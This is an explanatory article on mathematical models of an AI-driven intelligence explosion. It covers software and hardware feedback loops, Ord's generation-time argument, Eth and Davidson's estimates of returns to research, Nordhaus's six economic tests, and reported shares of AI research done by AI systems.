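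If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as technology improves. Jones attributed steady growth to a rising number of researchers. AI could change this because better software can itself supply more labour. If C is the compute available to AI researchers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

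dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this is the growth equation dy/dt = k y^(1+b) with b = λ − β. It has a singularity if λ is larger than β, because the exponent on A then exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors smarter.

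Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses the condition using r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, steady growth gives r = λ/β, so there is a singularity if r is above 1.

Their example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, so efficiency becomes infinite after 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months.

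Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months. Once AI can do all the research, they expect the number of researchers to rise so much that the doubling time might fall to a month or two. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that λ is 1.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
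| 0.5 | 2.0 | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 46-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 4,096-fold |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | infinite after 3.4 months |

### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson take most of their evidence from Epoch AI's studies of how quickly algorithms improved as the number of researchers grew. The central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

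They then adjust these figures by judgment. Better training methods and better ways of using a trained model multiply each other's benefits, which might double r. Efficiency also leaves out entirely new capabilities, and counting those might double r again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because, in the historical data, researchers also had increasing compute for experiments, which would not be the case with fixed hardware.

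The final range includes values above and below 1, so a self-accelerating software loop is plausible, but the range doesn't show that one would occur. The estimate for image recognition also measures the efficiency of training models, whereas L = CA depends on the efficiency of running them.

The adjustment for fixed hardware matters most, but its size is very hard to estimate from past data because compute was growing throughout. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, researchers may have found easy improvements each time hardware reached a new scale, and that source of progress would end if hardware stopped growing.

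A software loop with r below 1 could still greatly amplify growth in compute. If AI does all the research and C grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles where C^λ A^(λ−β) is constant, which gives

growth rate of software efficiency = [r / (1 − r)] × growth rate of compute

With r = 0.5, software efficiency grows as fast as compute. With r = 0.75, its continuous growth rate is three times that of compute, so if compute grew 4-fold a year, efficiency would grow 64-fold. Both would grow exponentially, with no singularity date.

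### Generation time

These equations assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, developers have to design and train a new AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If this time is fixed, growth advances in discrete steps, so a singularity is impossible.

For example, suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that dA/dt = k A^1.5. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, continuous feedback leads to a singularity after two years. Now suppose that the loop takes six months, and that each trip adds six months of progress at the rate set by the previous system:

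next A = A + 0.5 A^1.5

| Year | Continuous feedback | Six-month loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 2 | infinite | 8.8 |
| 3 | – | 72 |
| 4 | – | 4,100 |
| 5 | – | 25 million |

Fixing the length of every loop at six months removes the singularity, but growth still becomes extremely fast. The doubling time falls from about ten months in the first loop to 24 days in the tenth. Ord therefore looks for evidence of a singularity in the generation time rather than the doubling time.

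A singularity remains possible if the loop keeps getting shorter. Ord proves that growth of this kind has a singularity exactly when the times taken by successive loops add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, take two years in all. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite, so they can't produce a singularity however much each one adds. If the loops shorten quickly enough, adding the same amount each time is sufficient.

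Any minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. Suppose that no doubling in Eth and Davidson's eight-month example can take less than a month. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, followed by one month each. After eight months, efficiency has risen 64-fold instead of becoming infinite, and it keeps doubling every month. Ord finds it plausible that growth in a real intelligence explosion would speed up while AI shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential, and eventually level off.

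The loop's minimum length depends on what AI is improving. Ord gives examples ranging from seconds for the software tools around a model, to months for pre-training, to decades for a successor to the machines that print the smallest features on chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly because they change only a small part of the system.

Eth and Davidson reply that training itself could become faster. If developers made training 30 times as efficient, they could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Ord has the better argument on the narrow question of a singularity, which would require training time to approach zero. But a loop that stops shortening at three weeks could still produce very fast progress, which is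 Eth and Davidson's main concern.

### Earning and designing more compute

Generation time matters even more for the compute loop, because chips have to be manufactured. Ord retells an example from Solomonoff, in which computing speed doubles in two years and AI then takes over the research. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years, at which point there is a singularity. If designing and making a new generation of chips always takes at least a year, the first three doublings take 2, 1 and 1 years, so speed has risen only 8-fold after four years.

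The returns to hardware research look very high. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, the estimate is about five times. Forethought acknowledges that these figures may be somewhat too high, but they are still well above the estimates for software. The hardware loop would be stronger than the software loop on returns alone, but it is held back by the time and money needed to turn a design into working chips.

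AI could also increase its compute by earning money. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, model this with an investment equation. In slightly different letters, it is

dK/dt = a K^ζ − w K − χ

K is the capital invested in AI, a measures how much of the return owners reinvest, w is the share of capital that wears out each year, and χ is the cost of running and deploying AI. Capital can reach infinity at a finite date only if ζ is above 1, which means that a dollar of capital earns more when total capital is larger. Capital must also start high enough for reinvestment to exceed wear and running costs. If χ is zero, starting capital must exceed (w/a)^(1/(ζ−1)).

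For example, with a starting capital of 1, a = 0.85, w = 0.25 and no running costs, capital initially grows at a continuous rate of 0.6, or about 1.8-fold a year. It keeps growing at that rate forever if ζ is 1, but reaches infinity in about seven years if ζ is 1.2.

In the simplest version of this model, capital starts adding compute immediately, but data centres take a year or more to build and advanced chip plants take four to five years. If the example with ζ = 1.2 runs in one-year steps, so that each year's investment earns nothing until the next year, capital rises about 110-fold in seven years and never becomes infinite.

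Jafari and colleagues also give a fuller version with a backlog of orders, in which suppliers deliver a constant fraction of the backlog per unit of time. Some of every order therefore arrives almost at once, so this backlog by itself would only postpone a singularity. Ruling one out requires a minimum wait before any of the new chips can earn money.

The fuller version also limits borrowing and assumes that profits rise less than proportionally with capital. Jafari and colleagues show that capital then grows no faster than exponentially. This result depends heavily on the assumption about profits. If better AI made each chip much more valuable as the industry grew, profits might rise faster than capital for a while.

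Recent spending gives a rough but unreliable estimate of ζ. The largest cloud companies planned to raise their capital spending 1.77-fold in 2026, after growth of about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. If their stock of capital had been growing at that earlier rate, investment was rising roughly as capital to the power of 1.1 to 1.4. Taken literally, this meets the condition that ζ be above 1. However, these companies can pay for chips with profits from advertising and other businesses, and some of the extra money went on more expensive memory. The figures show that the companies are willing to invest, but not that AI's own earnings are paying for the expansion, as a self-sustaining loop would require.

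### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus looked for signs of the loop in the economy as a whole. He first circulated his tests in 2015 and published a journal version in 2021. The version described here is a revision from between those dates, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017).

He argues that rapid progress in computing doesn't necessarily speed up the economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace one input with another as prices change. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly eventually hold back growth, however cheap computing becomes. If it is above 1, businesses shift towards information capital, such as computers and software, and growth accelerates.

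Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth became enormous after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about his paper, notes that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean economic growth above 20% a year, which is not a finite-time singularity. In his model, output follows a double exponential once capital dominates production, so he tests for accelerating growth.

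In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of national income passes 80%. Nordhaus used that 80% share as the threshold for estimating dates from US data.

| Sign of a coming singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed | – |
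| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Failed | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Rising slowly | Passed | More than a century away |
| Productivity accelerating outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Failed | – |

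The last test checks whether official statistics miss the benefits of better technology. If businesses were getting much better computers than the figures show, their own productivity should appear to accelerate.

*Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as rejected, but one of those four is the elasticity, which Nordhaus called ambiguous. The date for capital's share is also approximate. The text of the 2017 version gives 2100, plus or minus 20 years, while the summary table gives about 100 years from the time of writing. Nordhaus was also cautious about the two predictions that passed. He noted that capital's share of income might have risen partly because of housing or measurement problems, and that the share of computers and information-processing equipment in the capital stock had fallen in the most recent period.

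Nordhaus provides strong evidence about the economy up to 2014, but that evidence would give little warning of a feedback loop inside AI companies. Software could improve very quickly in a few laboratories for some time before other businesses used it widely enough to change national productivity.

The test of information capital is the easiest to update, at least roughly. If US spending on AI data centres grew 1.77-fold a year from its 1.4% share of GDP in early 2026, it would equal all current US investment, about a fifth of GDP, in about 2031. Information capital would soon dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus's estimate of more than a century came from extending the trend from 1960 to 2012. The economy almost certainly can't sustain the recent rate until 2031, since that would leave no money for houses or roads. But the gap between the two estimates shows how loosely the data constrain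 Nordhaus's date.

### How much research AI already does

The equation L = CA assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, total research labour is H + CA, where H is human labour. If AI supplies a share s of that labour, a 1% improvement in software adds only s% to the total. With human labour and compute fixed, the condition for progress to speed up by itself then becomes λs > β, or

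r × s > 1

AI would have to supply more than half of the research labour at r = 2, the top of Forethought's range for fixed hardware, and more than 71% at r = 1.4. If r is below 1, even full automation would not be enough.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If this were also Claude's share of research labour, r would have to be above 3.8 for the software loop to accelerate, well outside Forethought's range. But the share rose so much in six months that it could soon pass one half.

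The 26% is only a loose guide to s. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The figure is also based on categories of work and doesn't measure how much each piece contributed to a better model. Claude may have done a lot of useful work on projects that people led, or led many projects that mattered little.

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities. Success rates measure what agents can do, but a feedback loop depends on how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took people as long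 as before, research would speed up by only a third.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. AI could already be speeding up research even so, because a loop can add to progress while companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips, but weaken if they stop.

A stronger loop would not show that a singularity was coming. Ord explains that whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at levels of technology nobody has reached, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity. An r above 1 today could fall below 1 as the easier improvements run out, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits.

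Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Release dates are a poor substitute. The gaps between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra were 23, 6 and 13 months, so they didn't shrink steadily. But these gaps leave out intermediate models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and include the time OpenAI spent on safety tests after training.
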